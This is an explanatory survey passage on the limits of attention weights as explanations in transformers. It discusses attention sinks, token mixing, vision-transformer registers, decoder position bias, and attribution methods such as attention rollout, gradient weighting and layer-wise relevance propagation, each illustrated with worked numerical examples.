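The transformer results come from two models that answer questions about images, while the other column includes many text tasks, so comparing the columns is risky. Within the transformer column, attention weights barely beat random scores. The test ignores the size of ΔC, so a token with practically no effect will fail it in about half of all cases. Some of the failures are probably tokens like the full stop, which have a large weight and almost no effect. A failure rate of almost half therefore doesn't mean that the most attended token strongly opposed the answer that often.

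The three-token example shows why the gradient helps. The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the logit changes as that weight changes, with the other weights held fixed. For "not", the gradient is −4, and multiplying it by the weight of 0.090 gives exactly the token's contribution, −0.360. The match is exact because the example has no layers after the head. In a deep model, later layers respond in more complicated ways, and the gradient describes only the effect of a very small change.

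Liu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the gradient's sign, but their results show that its size also has a large effect. On Yelp reviews, the failure rate fell from 0.31 to 0.16 when they multiplied the weights by the sign alone, to 0.15 with the size alone, and to 0.02 with both. On news articles, the rate was 0.07 with the size alone and 0.18 with the sign alone. Scores that use only the size are never negative, so they can do better than raw weights only by ranking a different token first. Raw weights therefore seem to have two separate faults here: they can't show that a token counts against the prediction, and they often rank the wrong token first.

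### Attention that rules an answer out

A model that solves Sudoku puzzles is a clear example of attention with a negative effect. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer in which each token places one digit in one cell. It solved 97.5% of held-out test puzzles. Many heads in its middle layers attend mostly to the digits in particular rows, columns or boxes.

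Kniazev and Fijalkow measured such a head's signed effect on each logit by passing its output directly through the model's final linear map. When a column already contained a 5, a head that attended to that column lowered the logits for placing another 5 anywhere in it and slightly raised the logits for a 5 in the neighbouring columns. When the column had no 5 yet, the head raised the logits for placing one there.

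They then replaced the outputs of three such heads, one at a time, with each head's average over 1,280 puzzles. The logits for illegal placements rose by 0.94 to 1.69 in the region that the head covered, and fell slightly in a comparable region elsewhere. So the heads do suppress illegal moves, but because the experiment replaced each head's whole output, it did not isolate the effect of attention to a single digit.

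The attention to the 5 is relevant to the model's decision, but it counts against writing a 5, whereas someone who saw a bright 5 on a heatmap might conclude that the model was about to write one. The sign also depends on the output. Because the same attention counts against a 5 in one column and slightly in favour of a 5 in the next, no single number per token, signed or unsigned, can express both effects.

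### Attention sinks

The full stop in the example behaves like an attention sink, a position that receives much attention but adds little to the output. Xiao and colleagues introduced the term in work on streaming language models, which handle very long texts by discarding old tokens from memory. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that such a model collapsed when the researchers discarded the first few tokens. Yet the first token normally only marks the beginning of the sequence. In a model with 15 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues found that the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average across layers, and 83% in one layer. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists similar behaviour in BERT, image models and models that combine text with images.

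The usual explanation is that softmax weights must sum to 1. A head that finds nothing relevant can't give every position a weight of zero, so it needs somewhere harmless to put its attention. A position with a short value vector serves this purpose. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that the weight on such a position then acts as a volume control for the rest of the head:

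head output ≈ (1 − weight on the sink) × average of the other value vectors

The average uses the other positions' weights, rescaled to sum to 1. In the example, the full stop leaves 0.335 of the weight for the two words, which together add 0.374 to the logit. If the full stop's score rose from 2 to 4, its weight would rise to 0.936 and the two words would add only 0.071. The full stop would still add less than 0.05. Its weight matters a great deal because it measures how far the head is switched off. Dropping the sink from a heatmap and rescaling the other weights removes this information, so a nearly inactive head looks as active as any other.

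*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a softmax model must form attention sinks to solve some tasks. In the paper's task, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors when it reaches a special trigger token, and zero everywhere else. The argument for a one-layer model is roughly as follows.

1. At an ordinary position the output must be zero, but the weights still sum to 1. If much of the weight fell on ordinary tokens, their value vectors would have to be close to zero.
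2. At the trigger, the model has to report the average of those same tokens. It can't do this if their value vectors are close to zero.
3. So at ordinary positions, nearly all the weight must go to the beginning marker, which contains no information that the model needs to report.

For a model with several layers, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one position. Ran-Milo also constructed a model that solves the task without a sink by replacing softmax with a function that allows all weights to be zero. The task is artificial, but it resembles what other researchers have found some heads doing in real models. One head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the beginning marker. Another, in Llama 2 7B, is active on computer code and mostly dormant on Wikipedia text.

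This explains why a head would need a sink, but not why the sink is so often the first position. The position itself seems to matter, not only the marker that usually occupies it. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, removed the marker from the input of five language models, and in four of them most heads still attended strongly to whatever token came first. Changing the positional information in that token's key made little difference. They suspected that the sink forms there because these models don't let a position attend to later tokens. The first position can therefore attend only to itself, and its attention output contains nothing from any other token.

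They tested this by forcing the 16th position to attend only to itself. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share of heads that gave this position an average weight above 0.3 rose from 0.1% to 74%. It rose in the other four models too, though only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B. So in natural text, the first word in a heatmap may be bright more because of its position than its meaning.

Researchers still disagree about what sinks are for. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work that treats a sink as a way for a head to do nothing, which limits how much information the layers mix. It also cites newer work that finds global information in the sink that affects the output. Each may be right about different sinks. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reports experiments that changed the value vectors of sinks in image transformers and redirected the attention they received. It distinguishes sinks that add almost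 nothing from positions that supply a shared, non-zero vector. The two look the same in a heatmap, so an analyst has to check the value vector before dismissing a large weight.

Removing a sink can also change a heatmap while hardly changing the model's behaviour. Some image-text models have sinks on uninformative image patches, and earlier work tried to redirect the attention on these patches to the rest of the picture. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) removed such sinks in several models. In the models with full attention, the freed attention went to the sink in the text rather than to the relevant object, and the answers hardly changed.

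Newer designs give heads another way to add nothing. Qiu and colleagues multiplied each head's output by learned factors between 0 and 1, and the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Heatmaps of the attention weights in such a model should be less cluttered, but they are incomplete because they omit these factors, which determine how much of each head's output gets through.

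### What raw weights get right

Raw weights record exactly where a head reads from, which is enough for some questions. In the Sudoku model, the weights correctly showed which rows, columns and boxes the heads check. Kadem and Zheng recommend using attention maps to form hypotheses, which researchers can then test by intervening on the heads. They mention heads that follow grammar and one that links "her" to "lawyer".

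Weights are also a reasonable guide to the size of a contribution when the vectors have similar lengths. This seems to be common for ordinary words in BERT, based on Kobayashi and colleagues' figures. Most vectors in an average head were within about 22% of the mean length, so a word with twice the weight of another will usually make the larger contribution. The largest errors are likely to involve separators, punctuation and very common words, which an analyst can watch for.

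Heads that copy text fit the popular reading of attention best. In small two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Given "not good . not", such a head attends to "good" and raises the logit for "good" as the next word. Here a large weight on a token does go with a large positive contribution to that token's logit. But Elhage and colleagues also had to examine the matrices that turn an attended token into an output, because a Sudoku head and a copying head can have equally sharp attention patterns and opposite effects.

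Many heads also attend to much the same positions whatever the text. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced all the attention weights in BERT, RoBERTa and another related model with their averages over many texts, and trained a new classifier on top. Performance fell by only 8% on average. On a name-recognition task, RoBERTa's score fell from 0.92 to 0.89 with averaged weights, but to 0.57 with all weights set to zero. The usual attention pattern therefore mattered far more for this task than the adjustments for each text. A heatmap of such a head mostly shows the pattern it has on any text. The better models lost more from averaging, so adjustments for each text may matter more in today's much stronger models.

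Even for a copying head, the weights apply to positions rather than words, as Kniazev and Fijalkow point out for the heads in their Sudoku model.

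## How much of the original token is left at each position

The difference between positions and words matters from the second layer on, because the first layer has already mixed information across positions. In "not good .", a heatmap of a second-layer head might darken the full stop even though the information the head took from that position was the negation. Brunner and colleagues describe attention after the first layer as attention between mixtures of words. They see the same problem in methods that add up the attention to one position over all layers, since the position may hold a different mixture in each.

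### Counting the paths

With full attention, every position can draw on every position in the layer below. A path from one input position to one output position through L layers makes L − 1 stops on the way, and each stop can be any of the N positions:

number of paths = Nᴸ⁻¹

In a two-layer model, information from "not" can reach the last position by three paths, going through "not", "good" or the full stop. With 12 layers, as in BERT, there are 177,147 paths, and for an input of 58 tokens there are about 2.5 × 10¹⁹. Choosing one of BERT's 12 heads in each layer multiplies the number of paths by about 9 trillion.

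The count doesn't measure how much information each path carries. Every small weight along a path shrinks its effect, so most paths probably carry almost nothing. The residual connections also carry each token's original vector straight up through the layers at its own position, but we have to measure how much of the token remains there.

### A small share that is still easy to recognise

Brunner and colleagues measured it in BERT with a method they call Hidden Token Attribution. For each hidden state, they calculated how strongly it responds to a tiny change in each input token. If ∇ᵢⱼ is the gradient of the hidden state at position j with respect to the input vector of token i, then

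share of token i at position j = ‖∇ᵢⱼ‖ / Σₖ ‖∇ₖⱼ‖

The shares at each position sum to 1. The inputs were 408 short texts from a paraphrase dataset, with 58 tokens on average.

| After layer | Median share of a position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

After a single layer, other tokens account for more than two thirds of a typical hidden state's sensitivity to the input. Even in the last layer, though, a position is about six times as sensitive to its own token as it would be if sensitivity were split equally among 58 tokens (1.7% each). Most of the sensitivity to other tokens is to close neighbours, although distant tokens gain influence in the later layers.

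The second experiment seems to conflict with the first. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to turn each hidden state back into the input vector it started from, then looked up the nearest token in the same text. In the last layer, this identified the right token 93% of the time.

Both results can hold because recognising a token takes very little information. Picking one token out of 58 takes less than six bits, while a hidden state in BERT has 768 numbers. In a simplified example, the full stop in "not good ." might have a hidden state of only four numbers. Three encode the original token, and the fourth encodes sentiment, which earlier layers copied in from "not" and "good". A linear map could identify the full stop perfectly from the first three numbers, but if the next layer uses only the fourth, the full stop doesn't affect what happens next.

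In BERT's last layer, another token has a larger share than the original at 30% of positions, but the map fails to recover the original at only about 7%. So at roughly 23% of positions or more, the original token can be recovered even though it isn't the main influence on the hidden state.

The map also had to learn where this information is stored in each layer. When Brunner and colleagues trained it on the first layer and applied it to the last two, it identified fewer than 70% of the tokens. A later attention head applies its own learned matrices, which may not use the same directions as the map. High recoverability therefore gives some support for labelling positions with their words, but not for treating the weight on a position as weight on its word.

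BERT may also be an unusually favourable case. It is trained to restore hidden words and to reproduce some words left unchanged, which encourages it to keep each token recognisable up to the last layer. Training a model to predict the next token encourages this less, because the last hidden state has to identify a different word.

### Why another measure finds much less mixing

In a follow-up to their work on vector lengths, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, came to a quite different conclusion about BERT. They split the output of each attention block into a part from the position's own previous hidden state and a part from all other positions. The block here consists of the attention heads, the residual connection and layer normalisation. Their mixing ratio compares the lengths of the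 two parts:

mixing ratio = ‖context part‖ / (‖context part‖ + ‖own part‖)

They calculated it in several ways on Wikipedia text, adding more of the block each time. The table gives averages over tokens and layers.

| What the calculation includes | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and the vectors they multiply | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with half the total assigned to the residual connection | 48.6% | 47.9% |
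| Weights, vectors and the actual residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same with layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Most of what leaves a BERT attention block at each position was already there, although the attention weights alone would suggest that context replaces nearly all of it. The heads contribute less than their weights imply because their matrices tend to shrink the vectors they multiply, and because much of the weight goes to positions with short vectors. Layer normalisation then reduces the heads' share a little more. An attention heatmap leaves out the residual connection, which usually supplies the largest part of the block's output.

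The ratio ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% across individual tokens and layers in BERT. It was higher in the middle and later layers for masked words, which the model can only fill in from context. Kobayashi and colleagues found that common words took in more context than rare ones in the two larger BERT models, but not in the smaller ones. So in the larger models, a position that holds "the" or a comma is probably a worse stand-in for its token than one that holds an unusual name.

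An average mixing ratio of 18.8% per block is compatible with an own-token share of 10.7%, because the share reflects the mixing accumulated over every block since the input. If each of 12 blocks kept 81.2% of what it received, and none of the added context led back to the original token, about 8% of that token would be left at the end.

That rough calculation does not fit the first layer, where it gives 81% but Brunner and colleagues measured 30.6%. Much of this gap may come from how the two measures treat many small contributions. Hidden Token Attribution measures a length for each token separately and adds up the lengths, while the mixing ratio adds the context vectors first and measures the length of the sum. Suppose a position's own vector has length 10 and 57 other tokens each add a vector of length 1, all at right angles to one another. The other tokens' separate lengths sum to 57,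 so the token's own share is 15%. But their combined vector has a length of only about 7.5, so the token's own share under the mixing ratio is 57%.

Gradients measure how sensitive a hidden state is to a token, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues measured the size of the vectors actually added. They object that a gradient ignores the size of the input vector. But their ratio leaves out the feed-forward networks, which can amplify either of the two parts it compares.

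A heatmap of a late layer is labeled with the original tokens, so the cumulative measure is closer to what a reader needs. The mixing ratio counts everything already at a position as the position's own, including context from earlier layers. It measures only how much one attention block changes the hidden state it updates.

### Whether image patches stay in place

A heatmap for a vision transformer usually colours patches of the picture. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) tested whether the last-layer hidden state at a patch's position still corresponds to that patch. They compared hidden states with input patches using a similarity score calculated over thousands of images.

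How well patches kept their original location depended on how the model learned to classify. In models with a separate classification token, like BERT's, patches in the interior of the image stayed most similar to their own location, while patches at the edge also resembled other edge patches. In models that averaged all the final patch vectors before classifying, patches were much less localised. This makes sense because averaging gives every patch a direct part in the prediction, so training pushes each patch to hold information about the whole image.

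Patches stayed localised even though every head in the highest layers attended across the whole image. The likely reason is the residual connection, as in BERT. When Raghu and colleagues measured which pixels affected a hidden state, the central patch stood out much more after the residual connection than before it.

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, also found that positions keep information about their own patches through most of the network, but they found an exception in the last layer. In layer 5 of their main model, one internal feature responded to the patches of a gravel road and not to the lizard standing on it. In the last layer, features responded almost evenly across the image. They also applied the final classifier, which normally receives only the classification token, to one patch at a time without further training.

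| What the classifier read | Correct on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Classification token, as usual | 84.20% |
| Single patch, average over positions | 75.75% |
| Single patch, best position | 80.16% |
| Classification token, kept apart from the patches until the last layer | 78.61% |

A single patch from the last layer was therefore nearly as good as the token meant for the purpose. The bottom row suggests that the model combines most of the information about the whole image only at the end. Ghiasi and colleagues compare the last layer to averaging over the image, and say this contradicts the finding that patches stay localised throughout.

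A vector can resemble its own patch more than any other and still contain enough about the whole picture to classify it, just as a hidden state in BERT can identify its token and consist mostly of context. This would resolve part of the contradiction. But Raghu and colleagues also found that classifying images from single patches worked poorly in models with a classification token. They trained new classifiers on ten images per class, while Ghiasi and colleagues reused a fully trained one, and the models were different too. It isn't clear which difference matters most. For a last-layer heatmap, it is safer to check the particular model than to assume that each vector still represents the patch at its position.

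### Patches that hold the whole image

In some large vision models, a few patches lose their local content long before the last layer. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, noticed that heatmaps of these models had bright spots in empty background. In the largest version of DINOv2, a model that learns from images without labels, they traced the spots to about 2.4% of patches, whose final vectors were roughly ten times as long as usual. These long vectors appeared around layer 15 of 40, mostly on patches that looked almost the same as their neighbours, such as plain background.

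Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single hidden states to find out what these patches contained. All values below are percentages of correct answers.

| Hidden state used | Patch's own position | ImageNet | Aircraft models | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 41.7 | 65.8 | 17.1 | 10.8 |
| Patch with a very long vector | 22.8 | 69.0 | 79.1 | 85.2 |
| Classification token | not tested | 86.0 | 87.3 | 91.5 |

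The unusual patches had lost much of the information about their positions, and a similar test showed that they had also lost detail about their own pixels. But they were far more useful than ordinary patches for identifying the type of aircraft or car in the picture. The difference on ImageNet was small, so the evidence that they store information about the whole image comes mainly from finer distinctions like these. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the model learns to recognise patches it doesn't need and reuses their positions for storage. A bright patch of sky in a heatmap may then mean that the model is using information about the aeroplane stored at that position.

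To fix this, they added a few extra tokens to the input, called registers, which correspond to no part of the image and which the model can use as storage instead. The very long vectors disappeared from the patches in all three types of model they tried, and the heatmaps became smoother. One register was enough to remove the visible spots. A method that finds objects from the patch vectors improved from 35.3 to 55.4 on one benchmark with DINOv2, but got slightly worse with OpenCLIP.

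Adding registers may not require retraining the model. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the long vectors to a small set of neurons and used this finding to add registers to already trained models, which performed comparably to models trained with registers. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) found that registers corresponded more to recognisable visual concepts, while the unusual patches corresponded more to structure and texture, so it is unclear whether registers simply take over the patches' role.

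A heatmap can be cleaner without being more faithful. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) warns that a model may come to take its information about the whole image from the registers instead of the patches. The patches then describe their own locations well, but it is harder to tell which of them the model's overall judgement came from. In *VGGT-Ω* (2026), a model that processes many images together, registers are designed to collect information and exchange it between images. Weight on such a register can't be assigned to a single patch, or even a single image.

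### Decoder models and long contexts

Most current language models are decoders, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The last position, which produces the next token, can draw on the whole text. Paths from input to output can only run forwards, so early tokens have more of them than later tokens do.

The effect appears in a simplified two-layer model of "not good ." in which each position divides its attention equally among the positions it can attend to, and heads pass on vectors unchanged. The table shows how much of the last position's final hidden state comes from each token, first with attention alone and then with a residual connection that supplies half of each layer's output.

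| Token | Paths to the last position | Share with attention alone | Share with residual connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 3 | 0.611 | 0.319 |
| good | 2 | 0.278 | 0.236 |
| . | 1 | 0.111 | 0.444 |

With attention alone, the first token dominates. Adding residual connections preserves the last token, and the middle token ends up with the smallest share. No word was more relevant than any other in this model, so the pattern comes entirely from the architecture.

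*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) works out the same kind of model for long texts and many layers. Its formula predicts a U-shaped curve, with the most influence at the two ends of the text. The prediction had a rank correlation of 0.99 with gradients measured in an untrained 24-layer model, Qwen2-0.5B, on 2,048 tokens. After training, the model kept the overall U shape but had sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents. The curve may partly explain why language models retrieve facts less reliably from the middle of a long text. But Chowdhury does not claim that gradients measure retrieval, and the peaks show that training can direct influence to other positions.

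*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) lets the strength of the residual connection vary from layer to layer. Earlier theory without residual connections had predicted that, with enough layers, all influence would end up on the first token. The paper proves that this happens if attention's shares of each layer's result add up to infinity over infinitely many layers. If the shares shrink fast enough for their total to be finite, later tokens keep some influence. Real models have finitely many layers, so the theorem describes a tendency rather than their actual state.

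They then estimated the strengths in trained models and compared each position's predicted influence with its measured influence for 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average distance between the predicted and measured profiles was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the theory without residual connections. The profiles are averages over many texts, and Herasimchyk and colleagues don't offer them as explanations of single predictions. The profiles are still useful as a baseline, since a token near either end of a text may have a strong influence partly because of its position.

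*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves an upper limit on how strongly the last hidden state can respond to each input token. The limit is proportional to the sum, over all paths from the token to that state, of the product of the weights along each path, with an allowance for residual connections. The proof treats attention weights as fixed, although real weights change with the input. If the sum is small, the token must have little influence, even if it has many paths. A token with only one path, like the last one, can still have a strong influence if the product of the weights along that path is large.

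Barbero and colleagues also showed that a token can be lost even when it sits at the last position, which produces the answer. In Gemma 7B, they compared prompts that asked the model to count a row of 1s, where one prompt had an extra 1 at the end. At around 50 digits, the final hidden states were so close that the model's limited numerical precision could barely separate them. With varied digits, this happened only in much longer sequences. In a related test, Gemini 1.5 had to name the last digit of a long row of 1s that ended in a 0, and it began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. Repetitive input is a hard case, and they found that commas between groups of digits kept the hidden states apart.

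Mixing seems to vary across a decoder's layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes early layers that mix broadly, middle layers in which attention sinks limit mixing, and late layers that select more specific information. But *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) reports that models with gated attention, which scales each head's output by learned factors, have no clear middle phase.

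A single hidden state also seems to hold only a limited amount of context. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated how much information the hidden states of Llama 3.2-1B contained after 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to 1,024 tokens. The amount grew with the length of the text and then levelled off, which happened later in deeper layers. The paper interprets this as a fixed capacity, beyond which a layer discards or distorts information. The model can still look up an earlier token by attending to its position. The estimate doesn't show which tokens a full hidden state has kept.

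None of this work repeats both of Brunner and colleagues' measurements on a large, current decoder. The exact figures for a token's share and recoverability come from BERT, a 12-layer encoder from 2018, on texts of fewer than 100 tokens. The closest measurements on decoders mostly concern the last position, and the models named above are small or several generations old. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* that context lengths have grown from 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. A late hidden state in such a long-context model probably does not depend mainly on its own token, but how much of the token is left there is unknown.

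## Tracing influence back through all the layers

A late hidden state blends many tokens, so an analyst who wants to colour a sentence by attention weights first has to divide the weight on each position among the tokens mixed into it. The simplest methods for doing this use only the attention weights. Others also account for the vectors that the weights multiply, the direction of those vectors' effect on the output, the feed-forward networks and, in one case, how the weights themselves are computed.

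### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, treat each attention weight as the share of information that moves from one position to another. They average a layer's weights over its heads to get one matrix W, which has a row for each position being updated. The residual connection also passes on what was already at the position, so they average W with the identity matrix I, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Attention rollout multiplies the resulting matrices across layers:

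- one layer: A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I
- L layers: rollout = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

The matrix product multiplies the shares along each path from a token to a position, then adds the results for all the paths.

| Layer | Position being updated | Weights on positions 1 and 2 | After averaging with I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.4 |
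| 2 | 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.75 |

For position 1 after the second layer, rollout gives

- token 1: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52
- token 2: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48

The raw second-layer weights favour position 2 by four to one, but token 1 scores slightly higher because of the residual connection. Without the identity matrix, the scores are 0.28 for token 1 and 0.72 for token 2. If the residual connection supplies 80% of each layer's output instead of half, which is closer to what Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT's attention blocks, the scores are 0.78 and 0.22. The scores therefore depend heavily on the residual connection's share, which Abnar and Zuidema assumed rather than measured.

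Their second method, attention flow, treats the same averaged weights as the capacities of pipes. A token's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and the chosen position. A path can carry no more than its narrowest pipe allows, and paths that share a pipe have to split its capacity. In the example, the flow between position 1 and token 1 is 0.6 through one path and 0.1 through the other, or 0.7 in total. For token 2 it is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The scores don't sum to 1 because the method calculates the maximum for each token separately. Flow is also much slower than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text makes rollout take 4 times as long and flow 16 times as long.

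They tested both on a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural, and on a sentiment classifier built from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They compared the scores with gradients and, for the verb model, with the effect of replacing each word with an "unknown" token. The table gives average rank correlations for the last layer.

| Scores | Replacing words, verb model | Gradients, verb model | Gradients, DistilBERT |
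|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

On the verb model, both methods clearly improved on raw attention from the last layer. But raw weights from the first layer, where each position still holds only its own token, had a correlation of 0.69 with the effect of replacing words, almost as high as rollout's. On DistilBERT, all three sets of scores were nearly unrelated to the gradients.

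Rollout addresses mixing but still has the other problems of attention weights. In "not good .", the head's weights of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665 become 0.045, 0.122 and 0.833 after averaging with the identity matrix. The full stop now has even more weight, although it adds almost nothing to the logit. Rollout would also produce the same heatmap for "negative" as for "positive".

In decoders, rollout scores are also biased towards early tokens. The shares of 0.319, 0.236 and 0.444 in the simplified decoder with equal attention weights were rollout scores. Abnar and Zuidema ran their experiments on encoders. They warn that a decoder's scores first need adjusting for each position's receptive field, the part of the input that can reach it.

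### Weighting attention by gradients

Gradients can make the scores specific to one output, because the gradient for an attention weight depends on which logit the analyst chooses. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, multiply this gradient by a second quantity called relevance, which divides the score for the chosen class among the numbers inside the network. Each layer's matrix is then

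A = I + average over heads of (gradient × relevance)⁺

where ⁺ replaces negative values with 0. The matrices are multiplied across layers as in rollout.

On images of two objects, this method produced a different heatmap for each object, while rollout can only produce one. Chefer and colleagues also compared heatmaps from a vision transformer with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. The overlap (intersection over union) was 62.0% for this method, 55.4% for rollout and 46.4% for raw attention. When they masked pixels in order from highest-scoring to lowest, the model's accuracy fell faster with this method's scores than with those from rollout or raw attention.

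Tracing influence through the layers accounted for less than half of this improvement. A version that used only the attention layer closest to the output still had an overlap of 59.9%. Agreement with an outline is also better evidence that an explanation is plausible than that it is faithful, because a classifier might recognise a boat partly by the water.

Multiplying gradient by relevance can also produce the wrong sign. In the three-token head, the gradients for the weights on "not", "good" and the full stop are −4, 3 and 0.05. Chefer and colleagues' rules give the weights a relevance of −0.44, 0.90 and 0.04. For "not", both numbers are negative, so their product is positive:

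- not: −4 × −0.44 = 1.77
- good: 3 × 0.90 = 2.70
- full stop: 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002

(The products use unrounded values.) "Not" now looks like the second-strongest evidence for a positive verdict, and removing negative values doesn't correct this. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) note in *AttnLRP* that this product generally approximates the square of relevance. Real networks have more complicated paths between the head and the logit, so the signs won't always cancel this neatly.

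In a 2021 follow-up, Chefer and colleagues dropped relevance and multiplied the gradient by the attention weight instead. In the example, this gives scores of 0 for "not", 0.734 for "good" and 0.033 for the full stop. The word "not" no longer counts as support for "positive", but its score of 0 doesn't show that it was evidence against "positive".

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 for image classifiers, keeps the negative evidence. It divides the logit among the numbers in the layer below, then divides each share among the numbers in the next layer down, and so on until it reaches the input. The shares, called relevance, should add up to the original logit in every layer. Sarpong and Commey use this conservation rule to distinguish LRP from methods that compare the input with a reference, such as an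 empty text.

For a linear step that computes zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ, the usual rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

with a tiny number added to zⱼ to avoid division by zero. Each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added. If a value of 4 is the sum of 6 and −2 and has a relevance of 2, the two inputs receive 3 and −1. An activation function with one input and one output passes its relevance back unchanged. Constant terms in the model also absorb some relevance, so in practice the tokens' scores add up to the logit only if the model has no such terms, or if the analyst counts them separately.

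Relevance scores can satisfy conservation and still be far too large. Suppose a residual connection adds 1001 and −1000 to get 1, and the result has a relevance of 1. The two inputs receive scores of 1001 and −1000, which sum to 1, but each is at least 1,000 times the size of the effect it is supposed to explain. Chefer and colleagues found this kind of instability in transformers and added a rescaling step to limit it.

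Early work on transformers applied LRP to only part of the model. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used it to find which heads mattered for translation, but did not continue back to the input tokens. A complete version also needs rules for layer normalisation and for attention, where the model multiplies numbers that both depend on the input. Most versions treat the rescaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant, but their rules for attention differ.

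### Whether relevance should pass through the attention weights

A head multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both are computed from the tokens. In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed treating the weights as constants, so that all the relevance goes to the value vectors. This method, later called CP-LRP, recovers each token's contribution to the logit exactly in the three-token example, but it doesn't explain why the head gave those weights to those tokens.

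Achtibat and colleagues developed AttnLRP to include that step. It works backwards through the head as follows.

1. Half of the relevance of each product goes to the value vector and half to the attention weight.
2. The relevance of the weights passes back through the softmax to the scores. If R(aⱼ) is the relevance of weight aⱼ, then score sⱼ receives sⱼ × (R(aⱼ) − aⱼ × Σₘ R(aₘ)).
3. Half of each score's relevance goes to the key, which comes from the attended token, and half to the query, which comes from the position being updated.

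In "not good .", the last position computes the query, so the full stop receives that half for all three scores.

| Token | CP-LRP | AttnLRP, through values | AttnLRP, through weights | AttnLRP, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | −0.360 | −0.180 | 0.000 | −0.180 |
| good | 0.734 | 0.367 | 0.159 | 0.526 |
| . | 0.033 | 0.017 | −0.079 | −0.062 |
| Sum | 0.407 | 0.204 | 0.080 | 0.283 |

CP-LRP gives the full stop a small positive score because it counts only what the head read from that token. AttnLRP gives the full stop a negative score, mainly because a higher attention score for it would take weight away from "good".

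AttnLRP's scores sum to 0.283 rather than 0.407. Achtibat and colleagues accept a gap like this because a softmax produces equal, non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero. They compare that output to a constant term in the model, which belongs to no token and can absorb some of the relevance.

The zero for "not" in the weights column is harder to defend. The rule multiplies by the attention score, which is 0 for "not". But a score of 0 still gives "not" a weight of 0.090, and changing the score would change the logit.

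*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows a more general problem with the rule of splitting products in half. Suppose a model computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If it multiplies 2 by 3 first, the rule gives half of the 24 to that product and half to the 4, so the three numbers receive 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. The order of multiplication changes the explanation even though the function is the same.

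You et al. confirmed this with two small networks for recognising handwritten digits. The networks had the same parameters and used attention without softmax, which makes it possible to regroup the multiplications. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, whereas a method that depended only on the function the networks compute would have produced a correlation of 1. An ordinary attention head has a softmax between its two products, which prevents this regrouping, and the experiment doesn't show how large the problem is in real language models.

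They also argue that the softmax rule is a poor approximation when scores are large but similar. The weights are then almost equal, and because the rule is based only on very small changes, it can miss how much the output would change if a token were removed. CP-LRP avoids the softmax, and in BERT its scores matched the effects of removing tokens more closely than AttnLRP's did.

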